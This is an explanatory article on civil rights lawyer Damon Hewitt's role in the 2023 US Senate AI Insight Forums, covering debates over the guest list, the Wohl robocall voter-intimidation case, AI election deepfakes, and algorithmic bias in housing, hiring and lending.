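# Damon Hewitt in the 2023 US Senate AI Insight Forums

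## What were the AI Insight Forums, and why did civil rights groups object to who was invited?

Damon T. Hewitt is an American civil rights lawyer and the president and executive director of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a nonpartisan legal advocacy group. Hewitt (2023) told the Senate in *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* that the group dates from 1963, when President John F. Kennedy asked for a body that would bring the country's leading lawyers into the civil rights movement. The Lawyers' Committee litigates and campaigns for racial justice, and its Digital Justice Initiative works on discriminatory algorithms and data practices. The Lawyers' Committee also convenes Election Protection, a coalition of more than 300 partners that runs voter hotlines. Hewitt had more than 20 years of litigation and policy experience when he succeeded Kristen Clarke as head of the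 group, according to the Lawyers' Committee's *Damon Hewitt Named Next President and Executive Director of National Lawyers' Committee*.

On 8 November 2023 Hewitt took part in the fifth of nine AI Insight Forums, closed-door meetings on artificial intelligence that four senators held between 13 September and 6 December that year. This forum dealt with elections and democracy, and it is the only one for which the attendee lists name him. By then people had been arguing for two months about who was invited. The harshest complaints came from digital rights campaigners, researchers and a senator. Civil rights organisations, several of which were invited, mostly asked for a larger role in the process.

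### How the forums worked

Two Democrats, then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer of New York and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, hosted the forums with two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Miller (2023) reported in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, for the news site Tech Policy Press, that Schumer had argued in June 2023 that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI. In May 2024 the four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy report, "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence" (the roadmap), whose appendix lists the participants.

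A Senate committee hearing is usually public. Members question witnesses, and the committee prints a transcript. The Senate Rules Committee's *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023) records one such hearing, held on 27 September 2023, and includes written follow-up questions from the chair, Amy Klobuchar, to Ari Cohn of TechFreedom, a technology policy group. Six weeks later, Cohn and Hewitt took part in the same AI Insight Forum. Its hosts published Cohn's prepared statement but no transcript.

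The hosts moderated the forums while the experts talked to one another, in what a schedule quoted in Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) called "a dialogue between experts rather than a traditional committee hearing". The forums were closed to the press and public. The Working Group explained that it wanted people who rarely meet to challenge each other candidly. The roadmap's appendix links to participants' written statements for every forum except the first. Accounts of what participants said in the room depend on what they told reporters afterwards.

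### What was at stake for civil rights groups

The civil rights groups worried most about algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system treats a legally protected group worse or produces worse outcomes for it. This can happen even if the system has no rule about race. Suppose an employer uses a program to pick interviewees from 100 white and 100 Black applicants. The program has no data on anyone's race, but it was trained on records of past hires, most of whom were white and lived in a few districts, so it gives points for living there. It picks 60 white applicants and 30 Black ones. A Black applicant is therefore half as likely as a white applicant to get an interview, though nobody intended the difference.

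Under the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, even when nobody can show intent to discriminate. In the example, the employer would have to justify giving points for address, perhaps by showing that living nearby matters for the job. That defence looks weak if address only reflects who was hired before.

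Schumer acknowledged the problem, saying in theGrio's *Senator Schumer rings the alarm about harms of AI for Black voters* (2023) that centuries of racism are "built into the information that these systems suck up". But who would help write the remedy remained in dispute. Janet Murguía, president of the Latino civil rights organisation UnidosUS, told Axios on the eve of the first forum that her community's perspective too often came in "after something's been developed, designed or written".

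### Who was in the room

Miller listed 22 people for the first forum, while the roadmap's appendix lists 31. Nine of the 31 are second representatives of organisations already on the list, such as Brad Smith alongside Satya Nadella for Microsoft. According to Axios, Schumer had asked morning guests who would miss the afternoon session to have a high-ranking deputy present, which probably explains the difference. The industry shares below use Miller's list, and the count of civil rights organisations uses the appendix.

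Miller estimated that public figures from well-known technology companies made up about 60 percent of attendees at the first forum. Across the first six forums, she counted 108 attendees, of whom 44 (41 percent) came from industry, nearly forty from civil society and fourteen from academia. If roughly 13 of the 44 attended the first forum, industry's share of the next five was about 36 percent. The civil society count includes labour unions and think tanks, among them the conservative Heritage Foundation.

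For a narrower count, the table includes only organisations whose main work is the rights or equal treatment of a racial, ethnic or other protected group. Color of Change, for example, qualifies because Robinson (2023) introduced it as an online racial justice organisation in *Statement to the United States Senate Insight Forum on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Topic | People listed | Civil rights organisations |
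|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum | 31 | UnidosUS; Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | NAACP |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | None |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | National Fair Housing Alliance; National Urban League |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Lawyers' Committee; National Coalition on Black Civic Participation |
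| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Color of Change |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | None |
| 8 | 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 | None |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | None |

That makes eight organisations. They sent nine people, since UnidosUS sent two, or about 5 percent of the 174 entries in the appendix. The rule excludes four borderline cases: the Anti-Defamation League (forum five), the Brennan Center for Justice (five and nine), AI For the People (six) and the American Civil Liberties Union (nine). Including them would bring the total to twelve organisations, with two at the national security forum. The third, seventh and eighth forums would still have none.

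### The objections and the replies

Critics objected to the companies' heavy presence before the forums began. *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (Lazzaro, 2023), published on 12 September, quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who described the guest list as one for staffers who "want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities". Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Axios that it would have liked more Black, brown, disabled and queer human rights organisations. Schumer replied on the Senate floor the same day that the group was "balanced and diverse" and included labour and civil rights organisations.

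Objections continued with the second forum. Access Now, another digital rights group, complained on 24 October that the event had "just a few civil society organizations", and named the NAACP, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The same day, 24 worker and civil society groups asked Schumer to put workers at the centre of the process. Their press release, Turkopticon's *20+ Groups Tell Congress*, cited a count of 12 industry executives, five academics, three members of civil society and one labour leader.

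Civil rights organisations were milder in public. Their fullest joint statement is the *AI Letter to Congress* (2023) of 17 October. More than 85 groups signed it, including the Lawyers' Committee, the NAACP, UnidosUS, the Leadership Conference and every other organisation in the table except the National Fair Housing Alliance. The signatories welcomed "the inclusion of some key civil society representatives" in the first forum and wrote that they "hope and expect" later forums to draw on civil society and on the communities that AI affects most. The letter is polite, and its criticism is mostly in the word "some". The often-repeated statement that Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference was "one of only four advocates" at the first forum comes from a podcast description in Haddad (2023), *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference*, and is not a quotation from Wiley.

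Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, attended the fourth forum. She told Miller that she had been unhappy with the balance of the first forum, "perhaps the most visible", but was glad that later ones had "more diverse voices". Industry's share of participants in the forums up to that point supports both observations. But more than 65 senators attended the first forum, while Miller lists eleven besides the hosts for the two forums on 8 November, one of which was Hewitt's. The improvement also did not last through the whole series, as Miller thought the national security forum, which had 21 participants, was perhaps the least balanced of the nine.

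Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected to the secrecy. After attending the first forum, she called closed-door sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law and asked why the press could not come in, Miller reported. Yeshimabeit Milner, the founder of Data for Black Lives, made the point more gently and without naming the forums. In a message of 27 September, *Congressional Briefing on AI & Civil Rights* (2023), she contrasted the "many closed-door meetings" under way with a livestreamed briefing that Senator Cory Booker and the Lawyers' Committee were to hold the next day. The hosts defended the closed sessions as a way to encourage candour. That defence has some merit, since executives speak differently on camera, but candour does not help outsiders check which arguments the senators heard and which they acted on.

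Critics also objected that the format muzzled the senators. Axios reported that only the four hosts could ask questions at the first forum, so the other 96 senators could only listen. Miller reported the "muzzling" complaint without saying who made it. The restriction seems to have eased by the third and fourth forums. Experts answered questions from attendees there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*, though most attendees that day were staffers because senators had votes on a spending package.

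Participants also had little time to speak. The first forum was to last at least six hours, or about 16 minutes for each of Miller's 22 participants. The fourth, on high-impact AI, the kind used in decisions about loans, jobs and health care, had two hours for sixteen people, or seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more there about banks' algorithms and communities of colour. "There just wasn't enough time for me to raise my hand again," she told Miller.

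Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of Clearview AI, spoke at the fourth forum. His company sells facial recognition software, and critics accuse it of training that software on people's faces without their consent. Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, said in the Washington Examiner that asking Clearview how to regulate AI was "like inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety". Schumer did not answer the newspaper's questions about the invitation. Several people in the room told Miller that Ton-That got a notable amount of speaking time, partly because the loose format let people speak freely. He said Ukraine had used the software to identify Russian soldiers and others had used it to track down child predators. A labour leader countered that facial recognition had also been used to watch workers and unmask protesters.

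Civil rights groups were concerned about more than Ton-That's invitation. Two weeks earlier, the *AI Letter to Congress* had pointed out that police had arrested people on false facial recognition matches, and that the overwhelming majority of those people were Black. The argument for inviting Ton-That is that senators could hear someone challenge his company directly, but the format did not guarantee that anyone would have time to do so.

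Schumer gave his most general defence on 15 November, at a briefing for Black media outlets. He said every forum had included people from the civil rights community, labour and critics of Big Tech, according to Black Enterprise's *Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer Addresses AI's Impact On Black Americans*, and that he had made sure each one had "a good number of people who cared about the issue of bias". By the table's count, civil rights groups were represented at five of the six forums held by then, but not at the workforce forum, where five of the 15 participants were union leaders. His looser claim about bias has more support there, since one of those union leaders, Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United, publicly warned of racial and ethnic bias in hospital algorithms.

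In describing its selection, the Working Group promised less than Schumer did. It wrote that it aimed to include in each forum the makers and users of AI, the suppliers of hardware and software, and "academia and civil society". Because that last category ran from AI researchers and think tanks to unions and civil rights leaders, a forum could meet the aim without including any civil rights organisation.

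### Did Hewitt criticise the guest list?

No published statement by Hewitt shows him objecting to who was invited. His organisation, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, signed the October letter requesting more civil society expertise. At the briefing with Booker on 28 September, he asked Congress to treat civil rights as "a core issue, not a sideshow", according to the organisation's published account, but he did not mention the forums. His written statement for 8 November thanks the hosts for the invitation. The organisation's release that day, *Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights President and Executive Director Addresses AI Threats*, described "a diverse group of participants".

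That was a fair description of his own forum. Its 18 participants included four people from technology companies (Adobe, Facebook, Google and Microsoft), two state officials, representatives of two civil rights organisations, and researchers from both liberal and conservative institutes. Hewitt told Miller that he disagreed with participants who saw no need for new regulation, but he did not suggest that the hosts should have left them out. When he criticised the process in May 2024, in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Senate AI Report Does Not Sufficiently Protect Civil Rights*, he objected to the content of the roadmap.

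## What did Hewitt tell the senators about AI and elections?

Hewitt's written statement of 8 November 2023 focused on a lawsuit that did not involve AI. In *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*, the Lawyers' Committee represented a Black civic organisation and eight voters against two political operatives, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman. Before the 2020 election, the two men arranged 85,000 robocalls, aimed mostly at Black Americans, that warned people against voting by mail. Hewitt told the senators that these methods already looked "primitive" and asked them to imagine the same scheme carried out with the tools available in 2023. Melanie Campbell, head of the organisation that sued, took part in the same forum.

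### The robocall case

The calls went out on 26 August 2020, ten weeks before the election. A recorded speaker introduced herself as Tamika Taylor, from a "civil rights organization" called Project 1599, and made three false claims about people who voted by mail. She said that police would use their personal information to track down old warrants, that credit card companies would use it to collect debts, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, wanted it to track people for mandatory vaccines.

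The evidence appears in the March 2023 ruling in *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Burkman sent a $1,000 cheque to a calling company, Message Communications, which dialled 85,307 numbers. Wohl found a Black voice actress through Craigslist, and she earned a few hundred dollars at most. He suggested sending the recording to "black neighborhoods" in seven cities. Hours after it went out, Burkman wrote to Wohl, delighted by the angry calls he was getting back.

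Judge Victor Marrero found the two men liable on every claim without a trial. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids anyone to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" a person for voting, or to attempt it. Marrero held that an attempt is enough, so the defendants could not escape liability by pointing out that all eight voters had cast a ballot anyway. He also held that plaintiffs do not have to prove intent or a racial motive. The threat does not have to be violent either, since a reasonable listener could fear arrest or debt collectors. One of the eight, Gene Steinberg, had an old conviction. After hearing the call, he gave up his plan to vote by mail, voted in person during the pandemic and later had himself taken off the electoral roll.

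Marrero also found a breach of the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871. The relevant clause bars people from conspiring to use force, intimidation or threats to stop voters from supporting candidates in federal elections. The emails between the two men proved the conspiracy. Their main defence was free speech, but Marrero held that the calls were "true threats", which the First Amendment does not protect. He also held that, even if they were not, the government could punish easily checked falsehoods told to frighten people out of voting.

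The ruling did not decide how much Wohl and Burkman owed. On 9 April 2024, a week before a jury was due to consider remedies, the parties settled. Wohl and Burkman agreed to pay $1 million, or $1.25 million if they missed a first instalment, Newsday (2024) reported. They would owe $393,000 if they met every deadline, according to Democracy Docket's *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement With 2020 Robocall Perpetrators*. They must also submit any mass election message for review 30 days before they send it. Hewitt said in a comment carried by The Independent that the settlement sent "an emphatic message" to anyone trying to stop Black people from voting.

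### Three lessons from the calls

Hewitt's first lesson was that even unsophisticated people can now target Black voters precisely. Wohl and Burkman used zip codes as a stand-in for race. Hewitt wrote that their successors could buy lists of Black voters for as little as 8 cents a person and refine the lists with predictive AI.

The arithmetic is less alarming than it sounds. The calls cost about 1.2 cents each, and buying a list of 85,000 people at 8 cents each would raise the total from about $1,000 to $7,800. Such a list would save money only if fewer than about one in eight of the zip-code calls reached the people the callers wanted, and in historically Black neighbourhoods the share was probably much higher. The 8-cent figure is also old, as Hewitt's footnote leads to a 2013 *Forbes* article about a data broker that sold lists of rape victims and alcoholics.

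Better data would, however, let callers target people by their personal circumstances. Targeting by zip code was so imprecise that all eight of the individual plaintiffs were white. The call affected people most when it touched on a private worry. Steinberg was worried about his conviction, and another plaintiff, Andrea Sferes, had medical debts and wondered whether collectors would get her details. Commercial data could identify people like them, which supports Hewitt's concern more strongly than the price does.

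The second lesson was that generative AI can write and voice many versions of a message for very little money. In 2020 an actress recorded one script. Fifty versions, in different languages or playing on different fears, would have cost roughly $12,500 at $250 a recording. Hewitt warned that cloned voices could imitate election officials, public figures or even relatives, and that fake accounts, emails and WhatsApp messages could follow up the call. He asked what anyone could do about a false message on election day telling voters that their polling place had lost power and that voting would resume the next day.

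He also cited the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that Russian operatives had used ordinary advertising tools and thousands of fake accounts to deceive Black voters. This is good evidence that the operatives tried to deceive voters, but weak evidence that their campaign had an effect. Hewitt himself raised this doubt after a separate hearing on 13 December 2023. In a footnote in *Questions from Senator Thom Tillis for Damon Hewitt*, he quoted a study of the Russian campaign on Twitter by Gregory Eady and colleagues, who suggested that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

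The third lesson was about trust. "Project 1599" echoed the *New York Times*' 1619 Project on the history of slavery, and "Tamika Taylor" was a name that news outlets had mistakenly given to the mother of Breonna Taylor, a Black woman whom police had shot dead that March. The callers were borrowing the credibility of real civil rights groups, and the National Coalition's Detroit chapter had to pull staff off its census campaign to tell people the call was false. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York put the cost of the response at $10,000 to $20,000, or ten to twenty times what Burkman had paid for the calls. Hewitt expected AI to make this worse by leading people to believe more lies and to dismiss inconvenient truths as fakes. He most feared that the communities under attack would "tune out of our democracy entirely".

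### What he wanted before the 2024 election

Hewitt addressed most of his immediate requests to companies. He said that AI firms should not release unsafe tools, and that services such as ChatGPT needed effective safeguards against producing misinformation. He also said that platforms should not "hand the keys" to people with a record of deliberately misleading the public, and that YouTube should not let election deniers return. He asked federal agencies and law enforcement to deter offenders in advance, because he considered redress after a lie has affected an election "woefully insufficient". He offered Congress five principles, covering discrimination, testing, liability, transparency and data.

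The request to YouTube is the hardest to defend as AI policy, since it would exclude people for past statements rather than for anything they did with AI. After the December hearing, Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, raised the opposite concern, asking whether bad actors could use algorithms to censor speech during an election. Hewitt replied that his organisation had seen algorithms used to attack elections but not to censor anyone.

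Meta and Microsoft were both represented at the forum. Miller reported that Meta announced that day that it would require disclosure of AI in political advertisements, and that Microsoft had promised the day before to help protect politicians from deepfakes. Meta's rule covered paid advertisements on its own platforms, so it would not have applied to robocalls.

### Did the law already cover this?

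Hewitt told Miller that he saw AI as a "force multiplier for discrimination, racism, and hate, structural or otherwise", not as an enemy. He said Wohl and Burkman could have used AI to clone his own voice as a "trusted messenger". By contrast, Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute who attended the same forum, told Miller that in voter intimidation a bad actor uses the technology, and that "all of our existing regulations did not disappear" when AI arrived.

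The Wohl ruling supports her on the case Hewitt chose. Section 11(b) applies to any person and any means. Marrero asked what a reasonable listener would have feared, and the answer would have been the same if a computer had produced the voice. Miller's own comment that no federal law could address an AI-amplified version of the scheme is therefore too broad.

Existing law applied even to the company that placed the calls. Message Communications paid New York $50,000 and agreed to screen election-related calls, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation vs. Wohl*. Robocall law also applied, regardless of what the calls said. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, fined the two men and Burkman's firm $5,134,500 for making 1,141 calls to mobile phones without consent, according to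 its *In the Matter of John M. Burkman, Jacob Alexander Wohl* (2023). The fine was $4,500 per call and covered about 1 percent of the calls they sent.

Timing is where Hewitt has the better of the argument.

| Date | Time since the calls | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2020 | 9 weeks | Federal court bans further calls and orders corrective ones |
| October 2022 | 2 years, 2 months | Both men plead guilty to telecommunications fraud in Ohio |
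| March 2023 | 2 years, 6 months | Federal court finds them liable |
| June 2023 | 2 years, 9 months | FCC imposes its fine |
| April 2024 | 3 years, 7 months | Civil case settles |
| December 2025 | 5 years, 3 months | Michigan court sentences them to a year's probation |

Only the first of these came before the 2020 election, by six days, and it worked imperfectly. Marrero ordered the two men to call everyone back and say that a court had found the message false. Their lawyer instead sent a letter saying it was difficult to comply while they faced criminal charges. On 30 October the judge still could not tell whether they had obeyed, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (2023).

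This was also an unusually easy case. The recording named both men, the caller ID showed Burkman's name and personal number, and they admitted in court to sending it. Someone using a cloned voice and a false number would be harder to find. Even so, the Michigan criminal case spent years in the state's appeal courts before the two men pleaded no contest (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case*, 2025).

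The courts also disagreed about why the First Amendment did not protect the call. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2022) held that the call was not a "true threat" but was unprotected because it was part of a crime. In June 2023, three months after Marrero's ruling, the US Supreme Court changed the test for true threats in *Counterman v. Colorado*, giving more weight to the speaker's state of mind. Protect Democracy's *Free speech and voter intimidation after Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) offered lawyers a way to defend Section 11(b) under the new test. Wohl and Burkman's emails would probably have lost them the case under either test, but few defendants leave such a record.

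Section 11(b) is a poor fit for Hewitt's example of the polling place with no power, because that message contains a lie but no obvious threat. Prosecutors had used a conspiracy charge against Douglass Mackey, who spread images in 2016 telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Hewitt cited Mackey's March 2023 conviction in his answers to Tillis, but a federal appeals court overturned it in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. The Constitution leaves room for a clearer law. Georgetown Law's *False, Misleading, and Intimidating Election Information* (2024) advises that governments may act against false speech meant to disrupt voting. Such a law would not have to mention AI, since a person can record the same lie without it.

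### The Biden call and the 2024 elections

Part of Hewitt's forecast came true within eleven weeks. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to save their vote for November. The caller ID falsely showed the number of a former state party chair. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call and said he wanted to warn people about AI. The man who made the recording told NBC News that Kramer had paid him $150. That is not much less than the actress earned in 2020, but AI made it possible to imitate the president's voice.

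The legal response partly supported both sides. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 robocall law, much as Huddleston would have expected. It later fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to a $1 million penalty and a compliance plan lasting until August 2027, according to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker for September 2024* (2024). But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

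The League of Women Voters also sued him under Section 11(b), and the Justice Department backed the League's argument that deceiving voters can amount to coercing them. Where courts accept that reading, Section 11(b) fills much of the gap that Hewitt's polling-place example showed.

Research on the 2024 elections offers limited evidence of the wave of deception that Hewitt feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, collected by the magazine *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), Sam Stockwell and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the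 US presidential result, but added that there was too little data on how such material affects voters.

That caveat matters for Hewitt's argument because a collection like *Wired*'s contains the cases that reporters noticed, and reporters notice public videos more readily than the phone calls, texts and WhatsApp messages Hewitt described. A call that reached only a few thousand Black voters with debts might never appear in it. Neither study could count the people who stayed home because of a fake, or compare the effect on Black and white voters. The research is good evidence against large numbers of visible, decisive deepfakes in 2024, but much weaker evidence about small, targeted voter suppression.

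### Falsehoods that nobody planned

Chatbots can also give voters false information when nobody intends to deceive them. In his answers to Tillis, Hewitt cited a Meta chatbot that took only days to pick up election denial and antisemitic conspiracy theories from what people were writing online. A chatbot can also make a simpler mistake, such as giving the wrong voter registration deadline.

Section 11(b) offers little help with such errors because, unlike in the Wohl case, nobody chooses the victims or wants them to miss the deadline, and a wrong date is not a threat. Hewitt's request for safeguards against misinformation addresses the problem more directly. So does the testing he told Miller he wanted before and after release, modeled on environmental impact assessments. Such testing could measure how many of a chatbot's answers about voting are wrong, but not how many people acted on them.

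## What did Hewitt say about housing, jobs and credit, and what rules did he propose?

Hewitt discussed AI in housing, hiring and lending in *Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* (Hewitt, 2023), which he gave to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on competition, antitrust and consumer rights on 13 December 2023. He added to his case in written answers to Senator Tillis, and the Lawyers' Committee published a model bill the same month. His forum statement of 8 November does not discuss these subjects, but the hosts of the AI Insight Forums had already heard related arguments from other people at the fourth forum on 1 November.

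### Civil rights arguments at the fourth forum

The fourth forum was about high-impact AI. Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance and Yvette Badu-Nimako of the National Urban League represented civil rights organisations, and Dominique Harrison, the racial equity consultant, raised similar concerns.

Rice (2023), in *Written Statement of Ms. Lisa Rice*, told the senators that discriminatory automated pricing costs Black and Latino mortgage borrowers $765 million a year. Hewitt later gave an estimate of $250 million to $500 million, from an earlier account of the same research at the University of California, Berkeley. In the version published in 2022, the researchers estimated the cost at more than $450 million and covered traditional lenders as well as online ones. Rice wanted companies to check for bias at every stage of a system's life, and she wanted Congress's auditors to review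 how well federal agencies oversee it. She also argued that the same mathematics could detect and reduce bias.

Harrison (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, said that people with little or no credit history struggle to borrow, so lenders look for other data about them. That data can help them get credit, but it may track race more closely than a credit report does. Harrison acknowledged that some studies had found algorithms could reduce discrimination in housing.

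In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) agreed that federal "guardrails" were needed against biased AI, especially in high-impact uses, but he did not say what they should be.

### How past exclusion gets into a model

Hewitt called redlining the "analog version of a discriminatory algorithm". In the 1930s the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew maps that graded neighbourhoods for lending. It marked communities of colour in red, for "hazardous", partly because of who lived there. As Rice recounted, the Federal Housing Administration then used the maps to decide which mortgages to insure. Families in the red areas found it harder to borrow, buy homes and pass on wealth. Hewitt told Tillis that the median Black household now has about $44,900 in wealth, compared with $285,000 for the median white household.

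Hewitt argued that companies now collect data on people whose savings, debts and addresses still reflect that history. A model trained on this data uses whatever predicts who will repay a loan or pay the rent, which may include postcodes and old debts. These can act as proxies for race, as home addresses did in the earlier hiring example. The model then gives lower scores to people from the areas that lenders once avoided. In Hewitt's view, it treats the results of discrimination as a person's own traits.

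As one example, Hewitt cited online retailers whose algorithms set prices partly by how far a customer lives from the company's shops and from its competitors'. Many poor neighbourhoods have few shops, in part because of segregation, so their residents paid more online than people in richer, whiter areas. A retailer could adopt such a policy without thinking about race, since customers with fewer alternatives will accept higher prices.

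### Who sees an advertisement on Facebook

An advertiser on Facebook picks an audience, and then an algorithm from Facebook's owner, Meta, determines which members of that audience see the ad. Hewitt argued that discrimination had occurred at both steps.

The advertiser's step is called targeting. In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with housing discrimination. The department said Facebook gave advertisers a button to exclude men or women, and a map on which they could draw a red line around areas to exclude. That year, Facebook agreed to change its targeting tools to settle cases brought by civil rights groups.

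Changing those tools did not fix delivery, the step that Meta's algorithm controls. Hewitt cited a 2019 experiment in which Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job advertisements aimed at identical audiences and checked who saw them. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female, and the audience for jobs with taxi companies was about 75 percent Black. Targeting could not explain these differences because it was the same each time. The experiment is strong evidence that delivery can discriminate even when the advertiser does not intend it, though it measured who saw the advertisements and not who got the jobs. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to build a system to reduce such disparities for housing advertisements.

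### Did algorithms reject the mortgage applicants?

Hewitt's best-known figure is weaker than he made it sound. He told the subcommittee that "mortgage approval algorithms" were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. The figure comes from The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology. Its reporters analysed more than two million applications from 2019 for conventional mortgages, which have no government guarantee. They controlled for 17 factors, including debt relative to income and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Lenders were more likely to reject applicants of colour than similar white applicants, by 40 percent for Latino, 50 percent for Asian and Pacific Islander, 70 percent for Native American and 80 percent for Black applicants.

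These were lenders' decisions. Most lenders first run an application through underwriting software from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages. Julia Angwin, The Markup's editor, wrote in *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021) that her reporters "couldn't see the decisions" this software made. The disparity could have come from the software, loan officers or both.

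The Mortgage Bankers Association called the analysis flawed because it left out credit scores and credit history. In a statement carried by RISMedia (2021), the association added that the reporters had ignored government-backed loans, which are meant to help people with lower scores and small deposits. The Markup replied that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removes credit scores from the public data to protect privacy. The bureau's own analysis included those scores and still found higher denial rates for people of colour. The Markup pointed out that federal researchers, too, study government-backed loans separately, CBS News reported.

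Later research with better data supports part of each side's case. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) studied nearly all US mortgage applications, using measures of creditworthiness that earlier data lacked. With those measures included, the racial gaps shrank but stayed "economically meaningful". In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) also used confidential data and found that differences in financial risk explained most of the gap in denials. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risks they could not observe probably explained some of it.

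If lenders rejected five in every 100 white applicants, an 80 percent higher rate would mean rejecting nine in 100 similar Black applicants, a gap of four points. A gap of one or two points would still mean 20 to 40 percent more rejections, but that is much less than Hewitt's figure suggests.

Bhutta and colleagues also found that the automated underwriting systems, which do not use race, approved minority applicants less often, and that these applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt. This finding fits the mechanism Hewitt described better than his own statistic does. If past exclusion lowered people's credit scores, software that applies the scores evenly will still turn down more Black applicants. A lender can answer that the scores predict who will repay. The question is then whether another method would predict repayment as well while rejecting fewer Black applicants,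 which is also the test the Lawyers' Committee's bill would apply.

### From five principles to a model bill

Hewitt gave the forum's hosts five principles for AI law, each in a sentence or two. In December he explained them in more detail and added a sixth, on enforcement. He called for lawsuits by state attorneys general, a federal agency with power to write rules, and a private right of action, which lets an affected person sue without waiting for the government. He had hinted at private lawsuits in November, when he wrote that no government could bring every case.

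The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023) turns the six principles into a draft statute for legislators to adopt or borrow from. It would place duties on developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The federal agency in charge would be the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

| Principle | What the Online Civil Rights Act would require |
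|---|---|
| No discrimination | Developers and deployers may not discriminate or cause an unjustified disparate impact |
| Testing before and after deployment | Both hire independent auditors before release, and deployers do so again every year |
| Duty of care, with liability | Both may offer or use only systems that are "safe and effective" |
| Transparency and explanation | People get a short notice, and can ask why a system decided as it did |
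| Data protection | Companies collect only the data they need, and developers get consent before training on it |
| Enforcement (added in December) | The FTC, state attorneys general and individuals can all take companies to court |

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bill's version also requires that a product work as advertised. This matters for hiring because the duty could cover a tool that is equally useless for everybody, which a ban on discrimination would not. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, told Miller after the fourth forum that some AI products do not seem to work for anyone. He had singled out automated video analysis of job candidates as a reason for scepticism.

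The bill also covers elections, the subject of Hewitt's forum. It would forbid using AI to intentionally deceive people about when, where or how to vote. That would cover his example of a false message that a polling place is closed, if the sender used AI.

The bill's definition of AI leaves a gap because it covers only machine learning and techniques of "similar or greater complexity". One of Hewitt's examples was a survey-based score that Los Angeles used to rank homeless people for subsidised housing. If such a score only adds up survey answers, it may be too simple for the bill to cover. Among homeless people under 25 ranked in 2021, 67 percent of white people, 56 percent of Latino people and 46 percent of Black people received top priority.

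### One tenant-screening tool under the bill

Suppose a software company trains a model to score rental applicants from 0 to 100. A landlord with 2,000 flats uses it and turns down everyone below 60.

Before selling the tool, the company must ask whether it could plausibly harm anyone. Losing a flat counts as harm, so the company must hire an independent auditor, who examines the design, the training data and the likely effect on protected groups. The auditor also records what the company did to look for a less discriminatory version. The landlord also needs an audit of how it plans to use the scores. Both send their results to the FTC within 30 days and publish summaries, although they may remove trade secrets. The company may not knowingly sell the tool for a use that its audit did not cover, such as screening job applicants.

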